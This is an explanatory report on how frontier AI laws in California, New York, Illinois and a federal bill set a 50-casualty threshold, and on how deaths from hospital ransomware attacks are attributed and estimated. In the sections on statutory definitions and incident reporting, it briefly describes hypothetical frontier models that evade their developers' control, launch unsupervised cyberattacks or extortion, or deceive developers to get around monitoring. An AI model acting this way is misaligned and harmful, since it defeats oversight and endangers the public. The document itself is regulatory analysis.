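# Deaths caused by cyberattacks and the casualty thresholds in frontier AI laws

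## The casualty thresholds and where they appear

Frontier AI laws place duties on the companies developing the most powerful general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models. California enacted one in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have since adopted laws with almost the same definitions. The laws concern only a few very large models and a few kinds of very large harm, and legislators had cyberattacks in mind as one possible cause. They defined those harms partly by casualties, so an event is large enough if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

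The casualty threshold is hard to compare with past cyberattacks because cyberattacks seldom kill people directly. If an attack shuts down a hospital's computers, a patient may die because an ambulance had to drive further or a test result came late, and there are usually other causes too.

A cyberattack is a deliberate attempt to break into, disrupt, alter or destroy computer systems or the data they hold. Accounts of patient deaths from cyberattacks most often involve ransomware, which is malicious software that locks a victim's systems until the victim pays a ransom. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves, turbines and breakers. An attack on operational technology can do physical damage directly, whereas an attack on billing or medical records harms people only by depriving them of something they need. Excess deaths are deaths above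 the number expected had the event not happened. Statisticians estimate how many there were without identifying which people died because of the event. For example, if a hospital would ordinarily lose 40 patients in a month and loses 46 during an attack, the estimate is six excess deaths.

The laws apply to AI developers, not to hackers, hospitals or utilities, which are covered by other laws. All three states define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

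### The shared definition

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines the key term "catastrophic risk". The same definition appears, with trivial differences, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), which is the amended text of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as SB 315. Each part of the definition excludes some cyberattacks.

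The definition begins with a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model "will materially contribute to" a harm. A developer therefore has to consider the risk before anybody is hurt, and the model need not be the sole cause of the harm.

The incident must either kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage and losses. Deaths and serious injuries count toward the same total, so an event that killed nobody could qualify. Legislative staff in California twice left out the injured when they summarized the test as a number of "deaths".

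The harm must also arise "from a single incident" in which the frontier model does one of three things: provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evades the control of its developer or user; or, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

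The definition therefore describes a cyberattack that a model carries out more or less by itself. A ransomware gang that has a frontier model write its code, but picks the targets and runs the operation, does not obviously fit. The weapons provision covers expert assistance only with the four listed kinds of weapon, which includes helping a person build a pathogen. On the face of the text, the definition does not cover helping someone break into a power company unless the model goes on to act unsupervised or evades its user's control. An unsupervised ransomware attack would qualify as both a cyberattack and extortion.

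The statutes exclude three kinds of risk: those from information that anyone could find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (their term for a general-purpose model of any size), those from lawful activity of the federal government, and those from a model combined with other software where the model did not materially contribute to the harm. None of the three states' lists of definitions includes "cyberattack" or "serious injury", which leaves courts and agencies to decide, for instance, whether a patient who got worse while being diverted to another hospital is a casualty of the attack.

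### From 100 to 50

SB 53's casualty threshold was more than 100 people in the version of 8 July 2025 and was later lowered to 50. The bill succeeded SB 1047, a more demanding California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of academics and policy experts, and SB 53 adopted several of its recommendations.

The change appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis written for a hearing on 16 July. The analysis describes the bill throughout as having a casualty threshold of 100, and says that so high a threshold captures "only the most dire situations". It then lists the amendments that the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, had accepted, and gives at least a paragraph of reasons for each group: disclosure of capability thresholds, a revenue test to spare small companies, faster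 reporting of imminent dangers, independent audits, and a scale of penalties. None of these groups includes the casualty threshold. The change from 100 to 50 appears only in the marked-up text of the bill, below a sentence that refers to "various clarifying, technical, and cleanup amendments".

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second *SB 53* analysis (2025), for a hearing on 11 September, lists more than a dozen changes to the bill since the committee last saw it, but again gives no reason for the bill's figure of 50. It also leaves out the earlier remark about dire situations.

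Neither analysis includes a reason for setting the threshold at 50 or 100. The closest is a principle that staff took from the governor's working group, that policymakers should attend to "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what people already accept from older technologies such as search engines. This is a reason to set a high threshold, but not to choose a particular number. Staff also reprinted letters from supporters and opponents, none of which contains an argument for one figure over another.

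One of the opponents' letters does address cyber harm. In it, the California Chamber of Commerce and allied trade groups complained that the July definition covered dangers that predate AI. They pointed out that computers and the internet already allow ransomware attacks on critical infrastructure, with similar risks of injury, death and financial loss. They suggested leaving "cyber threats" out of the safety protocols and objected to the phrase "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" as contradictory and far too broad.

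They got part of what they wanted. In the July text, a model had a "dangerous capability" if it could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", with no condition about human involvement. By September the legislature had removed "or assist" and required the model to be acting without meaningful human oversight. It had also removed "scheme, or course of conduct". The legislature thus halved the number of victims required but narrowed the kind of attack that counts, and the narrowing may well matter more for cyber harm. Suppose a criminal group used a frontier model's help to attack one hospital after another, injuring 200 people over several months. That was plainly a relevant harm under the July wording. It is doubtful under the enacted wording, because the model only assisted people and because the injuries came from a series of attacks. Lowering the number of victims doesn't resolve either doubt.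 The order of events suggests that the halving was not traded for the narrowing, since the number fell in July and the narrowing came afterwards. Neither analysis connects the two changes.

New York's original RAISE bill, A. 6453, as the State Senate published it, defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in damage. The bill did not require the harm to come from a single incident, and it did not mention cyberattacks separately. Hacking could count only as a crime that the model committed, solicited or abetted while acting "with limited human intervention". If a human used the model to do harm, the developer was answerable only if its activities had made the harm substantially easier or more likely.

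New York's 2026 amendment replaced all this with California's definition, including its casualty threshold. As in California, the threshold fell while the required degree of machine independence rose, in this case from "limited human intervention" to no meaningful human oversight. Illinois enacted the same definition. A separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, had proposed a threshold of 100.

The most similar bill in Congress is the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which was referred to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) again uses thresholds of more than 50 people and more than $1 billion, and it keeps the provision on unsupervised cyberattacks. But it adds cyber weapons to the weapons provision, so a frontier model creates a catastrophic risk if it gives assistance that is not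 publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear "or cyber" weapon. This would restore some of what California removed, because the definition would cover a human attacker who used a model to build the weapon. The bill does not define a cyber weapon, and it is not clear that ordinary ransomware is one.

The figure of more than 50 comes from the July text of the bill, which Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, has since revised. On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted the revised bill among three serious frontier AI proposals in Congress, alongside Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

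| Measure | Date of text | People killed or seriously injured | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, as amended | 8 July 2025 | more than 100 | superseded |
| California SB 53, as enacted | 29 September 2025 | more than 50 | law, in force |
| New York RAISE Act, original bill (A. 6453) | 2025 | 100 or more | replaced by the 2026 amendment |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 2026 | more than 50 | law, effective 1 January 2027 |
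| Illinois SB 3444 | 2025–26 session | 100 | separate bill |
| Illinois SB 315 | 2026 | more than 50 | law, duties phased in from 1 January 2027 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | July 2026 | more than 50 | referred to committee, since revised |

Some law-firm summaries still give New York's threshold as 100, which was the figure in the original bill but not in the law that takes effect in January 2027. The wording "more than 50" also excludes an event with exactly 50 victims. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the sponsors' summary of the federal bill, gives the threshold as "50+ deaths or serious injuries", which most people would read as including 50. Similarly, the original New York bill required at least 100 victims, while California's July text required at least 101. A difference of one victim would hardly ever matter with a bomb, but the total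 for a cyberattack may be a statistical estimate with a wide margin of error, so such an exact threshold is poorly suited to it.

### What depends on the definition

California's law does not forbid developers to release a model that poses a catastrophic risk. Committee staff called it a "very light-touch approach" that prescribes no particular safety standard and requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage such risks. Its definition of catastrophic risk mostly determines what companies must study, write down and disclose. New York's original bill went further and would have barred deployment that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

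The main document is the frontier AI framework, which a large frontier developer must publish, follow and review at least once a year. The framework describes how the company decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects its unreleased models from theft. The company chooses its own capability thresholds, so it has to translate a count of 50 casualties into something its engineers can test, such as whether a model can break into a defended network unaided.

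When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from its internal use of its models. Frontier developers of any size may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

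For incident reporting, the threshold of 50 applies to only one of the four kinds of "critical safety incident", which is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. Two others require only one death or bodily injury. These are unauthorized access to, or theft or alteration of, a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), and loss of control of a model. The fourth requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A loss of control that caused one patient's death would therefore be reportable. But if a hacker deliberately misused a properly controlled model and killed 40 people, the incident could fit none of the four categories, provided property losses stayed under $1 billion.

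The July 2025 version of SB 53 was also broader in making theft of model weights reportable whether or not it hurt anyone. The legislature later limited the category to thefts that result in death or injury. The July text of the FRONTIER Act does not require death or injury for either weight theft or loss of control.

Reporting deadlines vary by state. A developer in California has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Illinois has the same 24-hour rule, but its ordinary deadline is 72 hours from when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. New York's original bill also set a 72-hour deadline. Even a 15-day deadline is hard to apply to excess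 deaths, which researchers can estimate only once the mortality records are in.

From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file with the state's emergency management agency. Starting a year later, the developer must also publish a framework and have an annual audit by an independent third party with no financial interest in the developer.

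The definition of catastrophic risk also affects which employee reports California protects. Staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents are protected if they report that their employer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety "resulting from a catastrophic risk", or that their employer has violated the act. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. An engineer who estimated that a model might contribute to 30 deaths in a cyberattack would be protected only if they reported a violation of the act or were covered by California's general whistleblower law. A developer that fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework faces a penalty of at most $1 million per violation, down from the $10 million maximum in the committee's July amendments.

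## Individual deaths blamed on hospital ransomware

Counting the people killed by a cyberattack means deciding, for each patient, whether the attack caused the death. The fullest public records concern a woman taken ill near Düsseldorf in 2020, a baby born in Alabama in 2019 and a patient in London in 2024. Prosecutors investigated the Düsseldorf death, the Alabama death led to a lawsuit, and the London hospital reviewed its own care of the patient. The question about cause was not the same in all three cases, which is part of the reason their outcomes differed so much.

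### Düsseldorf University Hospital, 2020

Staff at Düsseldorf University Hospital discovered ransomware on their network on 10 September 2020. The attackers got in through a flaw in Citrix remote-access software, according to *German hospital ransomware attack (2020)*, an entry in a legal toolkit from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia. The flaw had been public since January. The hospital said it had installed the fix as soon as one came out, so the attackers may have planted their software before the fix and left it inactive for months. The ransomware encrypted 30 servers and took down email and the systems that coordinated staff, beds and treatment.

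The attackers seem to have hit the hospital by mistake. They addressed their ransom note to Heinrich Heine University, the hospital's affiliated university, and when the police told them that they had hit a hospital, they handed over the decryption key without asking for money. Decryption still took nearly two weeks. According to *Cyberangriffe auf Kliniken* (Teichmann, 2025), a German article on the law and ethics of attacks on hospitals, the emergency department stayed closed for 13 days and the hospital could treat only about half its usual number of patients.

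On the night of 11 September, an ambulance crew needed a hospital for a 78-year-old woman with an aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery that can kill quickly if it bursts. The Düsseldorf hospital could not take her, so the crew drove her to one in Wuppertal, 32 km away. The diversion delayed her treatment by about an hour, according to Landtag Nordrhein-Westfalen's *Auf neuem Höchststand* (2020), a written question from two state legislators with the state government's answer. She died shortly after arriving.

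Prosecutors in Wuppertal passed their file on the death to a specialist cybercrime unit in Cologne, which was already investigating the attack as extortion. The unit widened its inquiry to include negligent homicide, the offence of causing a death through carelessness. At first the only suspects were the unknown hackers, but Teichmann writes that the investigators later considered whether the hospital shared the blame. As of mid-October, the chief prosecutor in Cologne knew of no other patient whose complications justified extending the inquiry.

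According to Teichmann, the offence requires a breach of a duty of care, a risk that the accused could have foreseen, and a death caused by the breach, so a delay followed by a death was not enough for a charge. Prosecutors also have to consider whether the patient would have died even if the accused had acted lawfully. While the inquiry was open, Data Center Dynamics, in *Patient dies after German hospital IT systems were hacked*, raised the practical question of whether the woman would probably have survived if the hospital had not been under attack.

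After about two months, the prosecutors concluded that she would have died even without the delay. Markus Hartmann, the chief public prosecutor in Cologne, told the journalist William Ralston that the delay "was of no relevance to the final outcome" and that her medical condition was the sole cause of death. In *Fact check*, Pressman (2020) repeated those remarks to correct a September report in his *Fortune* newsletter.

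Other accounts put the conclusion more weakly. CCDCOE's entry describes the woman as so ill that she "likely would have died anyway", and Teichmann writes that the case closed because nobody could prove the causal link with the necessary certainty. If the link merely lacked proof, the delay may still have reduced her chance of survival, but Hartmann ruled that out. His version deserves more weight because he spoke for the inquiry and Ralston quoted him directly. Teichmann was summarizing five years later, and names Düsseldorf's prosecutors where the state's own papers name Cologne's. If Hartmann was right, the attack sent a dying woman to a more distant hospital but did not kill her, and she does not belong in a count of deaths caused by cyberattacks.

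### Springhill Medical Center, 2019

The Alabama case began 14 months before the Düsseldorf attack but drew wide attention only in the autumn of 2021. In July 2019, ransomware led Springhill Medical Center in Mobile to shut down its network for nearly eight days, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cyberattack on Alabama hospital linked to 1st alleged ransomware death*. Staff could not open patient records and lost access to equipment that monitors babies' heartbeats during labour.

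Teiranni Kidd came in to give birth on 16 July. Her daughter, Nicko Silar, was born the next day with the umbilical cord around her neck and suffered severe brain damage. Associated Press (2021) reported that the baby spent months in intensive care at another hospital and died in 2020, aged nine months. Kidd had sued while her daughter was alive and amended the suit in June 2020.

The suit's central allegation is that the attack kept fetal monitor readings showing a baby in distress from the clinicians who needed them (McGee, 2024, *Hospital Allegedly Skirting Ransomware Death Suit Settlement*). The suit alleges that if they had seen the readings in time, they should have delivered her by emergency Caesarean section. It also alleges that staff, distracted by the attack, skipped tests that would have revealed the position of the cord, and that a wireless tracker for locating medical staff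 was out of order, as HIPAA Journal reported.

Kidd also said that the hospital never told her about the attack, and that she would have given birth elsewhere if it had. To win on this claim, she would need to show only that another hospital with working equipment would probably have delivered the baby safely. Unlike the claim about the monitor, it would not require her to show what a particular doctor would have done with a particular reading. It also puts the fault with the hospital's decision to stay quiet and makes the hackers' role less central.

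The hospital said any blame lay with the doctor, who knew about the attack, and the doctor denied doing anything that hurt the baby, according to the Associated Press' *Suit blames baby’s death on cyberattack at Alabama hospital*. Even if the hospital is right about who was responsible, the attack could still have caused the death. The doctor might have operated if she had seen the readings, and it might also be true that she should have operated, or transferred the mother, because she could not see them. If both are true, the baby would have lived had there been no attack or had the doctor decided differently.

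The two sides settled on 15 April 2024, two weeks before the trial was due to start, so no judge or jury decided any of this. A month later Kidd's lawyers went back to court, complaining that the hospital was refusing to pay until she accepted new terms. The sum and the new terms are hidden in the court papers. Her lawyers suspected that the hospital either wanted to expose them to claims that they had breached confidentiality, or had changed its mind about the deal.

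A settlement is weak evidence of what caused a death. A hospital may settle because it expects to lose, but it may also want to avoid the expense of a trial or weeks of testimony about a baby's death. In an American negligence case, the plaintiff normally has to show that the defendant's breach of duty more likely than not caused the harm, and Kidd never had to prove this to a jury. The claim that the attack led to the Springhill death therefore remains an allegation, though it is detailed and the mechanism is plausible.

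McGee interviewed two lawyers who had no part in the case. Rachel Rose thought there might be other such deaths in the United States that never led to a lawsuit, because causation is so hard to prove. Steven Teppler expected claims about security failures to be easier to litigate than ordinary medical malpractice, since lawyers already know from data-breach cases which documents to demand. Both may be right, because internal documents can show that a hospital neglected its security but are much less likely to show what would have happened to a particular patient with better security.

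### Synnovis, 2024

On Monday 3 June 2024, ransomware hit Synnovis, a supplier whose laboratories test blood and other samples for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. The next day, NHS England's *NHS London statement on Synnovis ransomware cyber attack* (2024) reported a significant impact at two large hospital groups, Guy's and St Thomas' and King's College Hospital. Emergency care stayed open, unlike in Düsseldorf, but doctors might have to wait a long time for test results.

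The disruption lasted for months. The laboratories could not cross-match blood (check that a donor's blood suits the patient), so the hospitals had to use type O, which most people can safely receive. By the time services had almost recovered, the two groups had postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to NHS England's *Latest media statement on Synnovis cyber-attack*.

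The trust that runs King's College Hospital disclosed the death on 25 June 2025, more than a year after the attack. It told HSJ (2025), a trade publication for health service managers, that one patient had "died unexpectedly" during the disruption. Its review of the patient's care found "a number of contributing factors", including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack. The trust had met the family and shared the findings. Synnovis' chief executive, Mark Dollar, repeated the finding in a statement of regret.

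The trust did not say what the other factors were, as Pharmacy Business' *UK health officials say patient's death partially down to cyberattack* noted. It also withheld the patient's age and date of death, citing confidentiality, according to GB News' *NHS cyber attack death confirmed as patient dies after blood test delay*. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how much a prompt result would have changed. The patient might have needed an urgent treatment that depended on the test, or might have been so ill for other reasons that the result would have made little difference.

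The trust reached its conclusion through a patient safety incident investigation, which the National Health Service (NHS) uses to learn from care that has gone wrong. The investigators look for all the contributing factors so that the hospital can fix them, and they do not decide whether anyone is legally liable. They did not need to establish that the patient would have lived with a faster test, and the trust did not claim this in its statement. Some of the press did claim it, including The Independent, which wrote that the patient had died "as a result of" the long wait and then quoted the trust's more careful words.

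### Why the answer depends on the test

The prosecutors in Cologne were looking for a but-for cause, meaning one without which the death would not have happened when it did, while the investigators at King's were looking for contributing factors. A contributing factor is one of several things that made a death more likely, whether or not it was decisive.

The but-for test is hard to pass because nobody can observe what would have happened to the patient without the attack. A contributing factor is easier to establish. If a patient's test result was late, and the patient died of an illness that doctors know becomes more dangerous with such delays, an investigator can reasonably list the delay as a contributing factor.

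Suppose 100 people fall ill with the same dangerous condition. With prompt treatment 70 of them would die, but after an hour's delay 80 die. The delay has killed ten people, but no one can tell which ten. For any one of the 80 dead, the chance that prompt treatment would have saved them is ten in 80, or 12.5%. No family could win a civil case on those odds alone, and no prosecutor could come close to a conviction. But the delay raised the risk for all 80, so a hospital review could fairly list it as a contributing factor in each death.

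An investigator who counted only named patients who provably would have survived without the attack would report no deaths. A statistician would estimate ten excess deaths, and someone who added up the hospital's reviews would report 80. Only the last figure exceeds the casualty threshold in the frontier AI laws, which use their own causal phrase, "materially contribute".

The arithmetic can be put more generally. Let p₀ be the chance of dying with prompt treatment and p₁ the chance of dying after a delay, and assume that the delay never does anyone any good. The chance that a given patient who died after a delay would otherwise have survived is then

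(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

This is greater than one half only if the delay more than doubled the risk of death. That is impossible for a patient who already had a 60% chance of dying, because the risk cannot rise above 100%. Courts do not express the criminal standard of proof as a percentage, but if it were 95%, the delay would have to multiply the risk by twenty. The test is therefore hardest to pass for very sick patients, who are often the ones most endangered by delay.

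Evidence about the individual patient can overcome these odds, and on that evidence the Springhill claim looks stronger than the other two. Most babies survive birth, and an emergency Caesarean is a standard response to a baby in distress. If the readings showed what the lawsuit says they showed, the baby's risk of dying was probably low without the attack and much higher with it, and a jury might well have found that the loss of the readings was a but-for cause. The woman in Düsseldorf, by contrast, had a condition that was likely to kill her whichever hospital the ambulance took her to.

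The difference between the tests does not fully explain why the two European cases reached different conclusions. Taken literally, Hartmann's finding means that the delay in Düsseldorf did not contribute to the death at all. The medical details of the London death, which the trust has not published, might show that it passes a but-for test. A hospital review can count a late blood test as one of several contributing factors, while a prosecutor would usually need more, but the published facts are not enough to tell whether a prosecutor would have dropped the London case.

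German prosecutors require equally strong proof of causation in disasters that don't involve computers. In April 2024 they ended a negligent-homicide inquiry into two members of a district crisis team over deaths in the July 2021 floods, as DW's *German prosecutors drop probe over 2021 deadly flooding* (2024) reported. There was not enough evidence that quicker action would have prevented the deaths. A faster warning could still have saved lives, just as the delay in the invented figures above could still have done harm. Criminal courts need strict proof because they can punish someone for the death, so a count of criminal findings will underestimate how many people an attack killed.

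### Claims to be the first death

Journalists have called each of the three deaths the "first". In September 2020 the New York Times described the Düsseldorf case as "the first known death from a cyberattack", as quoted later by Pressman, and DW's *Police probe lethal cyberattack on hospital* (2020) reported suggestions that it was the first death from ransomware. The prosecutors' conclusion showed that those claims were wrong, but they continued to circulate. Microsoft cited the death in a blog post in November 2020, the same week Ralston's correction appeared. In 2025 Teichmann still described the case as presumably the first of its kind, while acknowledging that the inquiry had ended without charges.

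The Springhill case is better supported as a legal first than as the first death caused by ransomware. McGee calls it the first death claim over ransomware to reach a settlement, and believes it was the first lawsuit of its kind in the United States. Neither description depends on whether the attack caused the baby's death. Becker's Hospital Review also avoided asserting causation, writing of the first "alleged" ransomware death.

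The London death is the only one of the three cases in this section in which an official investigation found that the attack had played a part. It was not necessarily the first such death in the world, since patients may have died in earlier attacks without anyone looking into the cause. When the death became public, Claims Journal's *Cyberattack on UK Health Firm Contributed to Patient Death* (2025) called it a "first known case". Pharmacy Business more cautiously called it "one of the first confirmations". Digital Health's *Patient death linked to cyber attack on NHS pathology provider* (2025) was more precise, calling it the first confirmed death linked to that particular attack.

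In November 2026, Monadnock Community Hospital in New Hampshire diverted ambulances and postponed elective care during an outage suspected to involve a cyberattack, according to DysruptionHub's *Monadnock Community Hospital in New Hampshire diverts ambulances amid suspected cyber incident* (2026). It is too early to know whether the diversion harmed anyone. The London finding took a year to become public, and the Alabama allegations took two years to reach the national press, so a lack of reported deaths in the weeks after an attack is weak evidence that nobody died.

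Official records may not fill the gap either. Members of the North Rhine-Westphalia parliament asked how many cyberattacks on critical infrastructure had delayed treatment or killed patients in the previous five years. The state government knew of only the Düsseldorf case among hospitals large enough to count as critical infrastructure. It kept no statistics for smaller hospitals and doctors' practices, and said a complete answer would require going through every cybercrime file by hand.

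## Studies of patient mortality after hospital ransomware

Prosecutors and hospital reviewers seldom examine a death during a cyberattack as closely as they did in Düsseldorf and London, so a list of investigated cases probably misses some deaths. Researchers have tried to account for these by estimating excess deaths. The largest such study is *Hacked to Pieces?* (2026), by Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay of the University of Minnesota, published in the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*. It analyzed six years of ransomware attacks on American hospitals and found that patients who were in hospital when an attack began became about a third more likely to die there. It is less clear how many of those patients would otherwise have lived much longer.

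### How a locked system puts patients at risk

Hospitals that lose their computers usually go back to paper. Doctors can't look up a patient's diagnoses, medicines, allergies and earlier test results in the electronic record, so mistakes become easier to make. When ransomware hit the Ascension hospital chain, staff in Detroit gave a man a dangerous narcotic meant for another patient after a paperwork mix-up. His breathing slowed so much that he needed a ventilator, an emergency doctor said in The Hospitalist's *US Hospitals Prone to Cyberattacks Like One That Impacted Patient Care*.

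Test results also take longer. A laboratory may still be able to analyze a blood sample, but staff have to label it by hand and find another way to deliver the result. One hospital worker reported a four-hour delay for troponin, a blood test used to diagnose heart attacks. Scans matter just as much in a stroke, because a clot-dissolving drug can kill a patient whose brain is bleeding, and doctors need an image to tell a clot from a bleed. *Hacked to Pieces?*, an earlier working paper by the Minnesota team of McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, reports that hospitals' revenue from outpatient imaging fell by 44% in the first week of an attack.

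Intensive care units use computers to calculate drug doses and run networked ventilators, monitors and infusion pumps. Some attacks also disable pagers, telephones and electronic door locks, and staff have described patients dying while colleagues could not reach the people they needed.

A hospital hit by ransomware may ask ambulances to go elsewhere. McGlave and colleagues found that 26% fewer emergency patients arrived by ambulance in the first week. Diverted patients spend longer on the road, and the hospitals that receive them have more people to treat with the same staff and beds, so their other patients may wait longer too.

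The troponin delay and the accounts from intensive care come from *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 184 posts on Reddit health forums and 59 published studies from 13 countries, and catalogued 316 kinds of harm. Some of these harms would take months to show up in death records, if they ever did. For example, cancer doctors had to reconstruct chemotherapy doses from memory, and patients in Ireland missed radiotherapy sessions, which gave their tumours time to regrow. The review describes how patients come to harm, but not how often. Most of the studies were qualitative, nobody can check the Reddit posts, and the studies measured things too different to combine into one estimate.

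Nearly 75% of ransomware attacks on American hospitals disrupted care, according to *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack*, but many disruptions were small. McGlave and colleagues point out that less treatment does not always mean more deaths, because American hospitals often overtreat patients. An earlier study found that heart patients had fewer intensive treatments while senior cardiologists were away at conferences, and no more of them died. But mortality rose in New York hospitals during nurses' strikes. Disrupted care could plausibly cause extra deaths, but mortality data are needed to show whether it has.

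### The Minnesota study

The researchers first built a database of ransomware attacks on American healthcare providers from 2016 to 2021. They combined records from a commercial threat-monitoring company with the breach reports that providers must file with the federal government, then searched news coverage for signs of disruption. In the working paper, they counted 374 attacks, 74 of which affected a total of 163 hospitals.

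The researchers linked the hospitals to insurance claims from Medicare, the federal programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. The claims record when each patient arrived and left, what they were diagnosed with, and whether they died in hospital. The data cover everyone in traditional Medicare, in which the government pays providers for each service, but not younger patients with other insurance.

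An attack changes which patients arrive at a hospital, so a simple comparison of patients who arrived during an attack with those who arrived a month earlier could mislead. The number of patients at attacked hospitals fell by 17 to 24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks, according to the article's abstract, reprinted in *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. In the working paper, the fall in admissions was entirely in unplanned ones. The proportion of inpatients with a heart attack, stroke or sepsis also fell, from 14.8% to about 13.1%. A hospital that sent its sickest patients elsewhere might have a lower death rate during an attack even if its care had become worse.

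The researchers therefore concentrated on patients who were already in hospital when staff discovered the attack, because the attack could not have influenced which patients were admitted before anyone knew about it. They compared these patients with those who had arrived in the previous five weeks and whose stay had ended before the attack.

This creates another problem, because the patients in a hospital on any particular day are sicker on average than those who have recently left. People with short stays go home quickly, while seriously ill people stay for weeks. To correct for this, the researchers made the same comparison, using the same date, at hospitals that were not under attack. This is a difference-in-differences design, and their equation can be written as

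Yᵢₕₐₜ = αₕ + γₜ + β₁Eᵢₕₐ + β₂Aₕₐ + β₃(Eᵢₕₐ × Aₕₐ) + θXᵢ + εᵢₕₐₜ

The subscripts stand for the admission (i), the hospital (h), the attack (a) and the date (t). The other symbols are:

- Y is 1 if the patient died in hospital and 0 otherwise.
- α and γ allow for lasting differences between hospitals and for differences between days of the week and times of year.
- E is 1 if the patient was in hospital on the day of the attack and 0 if the stay had already ended.
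- A is 1 if the hospital was the one under attack and 0 if it was a control.
- X stands for details such as age, chronic illnesses and whether the patient needed intensive care, and θ for their effects.
- ε is whatever the equation leaves unexplained.

β₃ is the effect of the attack. A version of the calculation that ignores patients' characteristics makes it easier to see why. At the control hospitals, patients who were there on the day of the attack were 2.77 percentage points more likely to die in hospital than those who had already left. At the attacked hospitals, the gap was 3.95 points. The extra 1.18 points are β₃.

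The result can be read as causal only if the two gaps would have been the same without the attack. One reason to believe this is that hospitals cannot foresee an attack and change their mix of patients beforehand. Neprash and colleagues also found that patient numbers, revenue and mortality in the preceding week did not predict the timing of an attack. Adjusting for patients' characteristics explained almost all of the extra risk among people who were in hospital that day, but changed the estimated effect of the attack only from 1.18 to 1.27 points. The estimate would probably have changed more if patients at the attacked hospitals had been sicker that day.

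#### The two control groups

The first control group consisted of similar hospitals in the same state but in a different referral region, the area within which patients usually travel for specialist care. Hospitals in one state work under the same state rules, and excluding the attacked hospital's own region keeps overloaded neighbours out of the comparison. The attacked hospitals were larger than the matched hospitals, and 3.1% of their Medicare inpatients died in hospital in 2019, compared with 2.7% at the matched hospitals. The equation can allow for a steady difference in mortality, but not for mortality that was already rising faster in one group.

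The second comparison group was hospitals that ransomware hit at least five weeks later. These should resemble the attacked hospitals in whatever makes a hospital an attractive or easy target. But most of the attacks happened in 2020 and 2021, which left fewer suitable comparisons.

The estimates were similar for the two comparison groups. In-hospital mortality rose by 1.27 percentage points in the comparison with matched controls, where the average was 3.74%, and by 1.40 points in the comparison with future victims, where it was 3.64%. These are relative increases of 34% and 38%. However, the standard errors are large and imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 0.4 to 2.1 points and 0.5 to 2.3 points, so the data are compatible with relative increases from just over a tenth to more than half.

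When the researchers left out the two largest attacks, on Universal Health Services and the Hackensack health system, the estimates fell only slightly, to 1.15 and 1.26 points. With less data, though, the 1.15-point estimate was no longer significant at the usual 5% level.

Straw and colleagues report the article's total as 69 to 76 deaths among Medicare patients over the study period, or about one a month. This total leaves out most patients in the famous individual cases, because babies are not usually in Medicare and a patient whose ambulance went to another hospital, as in Düsseldorf, would not have been an inpatient when the attack began.

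#### How the estimates changed

The working paper's conclusion was weaker. Relative to the first control group, mortality rose by 0.77 points, with a P value of 0.07. If attacks had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time. Relative to the second control group, mortality rose by 1.2 points, close to the published figure.

| Version and control group | Usual in-hospital mortality | Rise in in-hospital mortality, points (standard error) | Rise in 30-day mortality, points (standard error) |
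|---|---|---|---|
| Working paper, same state | 3.72% | 0.77 (0.42) | 0.17 (0.51) |
| Working paper, future victims | 3.38% | 1.23 (0.47) | 0.29 (0.54) |
| Working paper, severe attacks, same state | 3.57% | 1.28 (0.53) | 0.26 (0.69) |
| Working paper, severe attacks, future victims | 3.38% | 1.87 (0.61) | 0.52 (0.69) |
| Article, matched hospitals in same state | 3.74% | 1.27 (0.44) | none in abstract or appendix |
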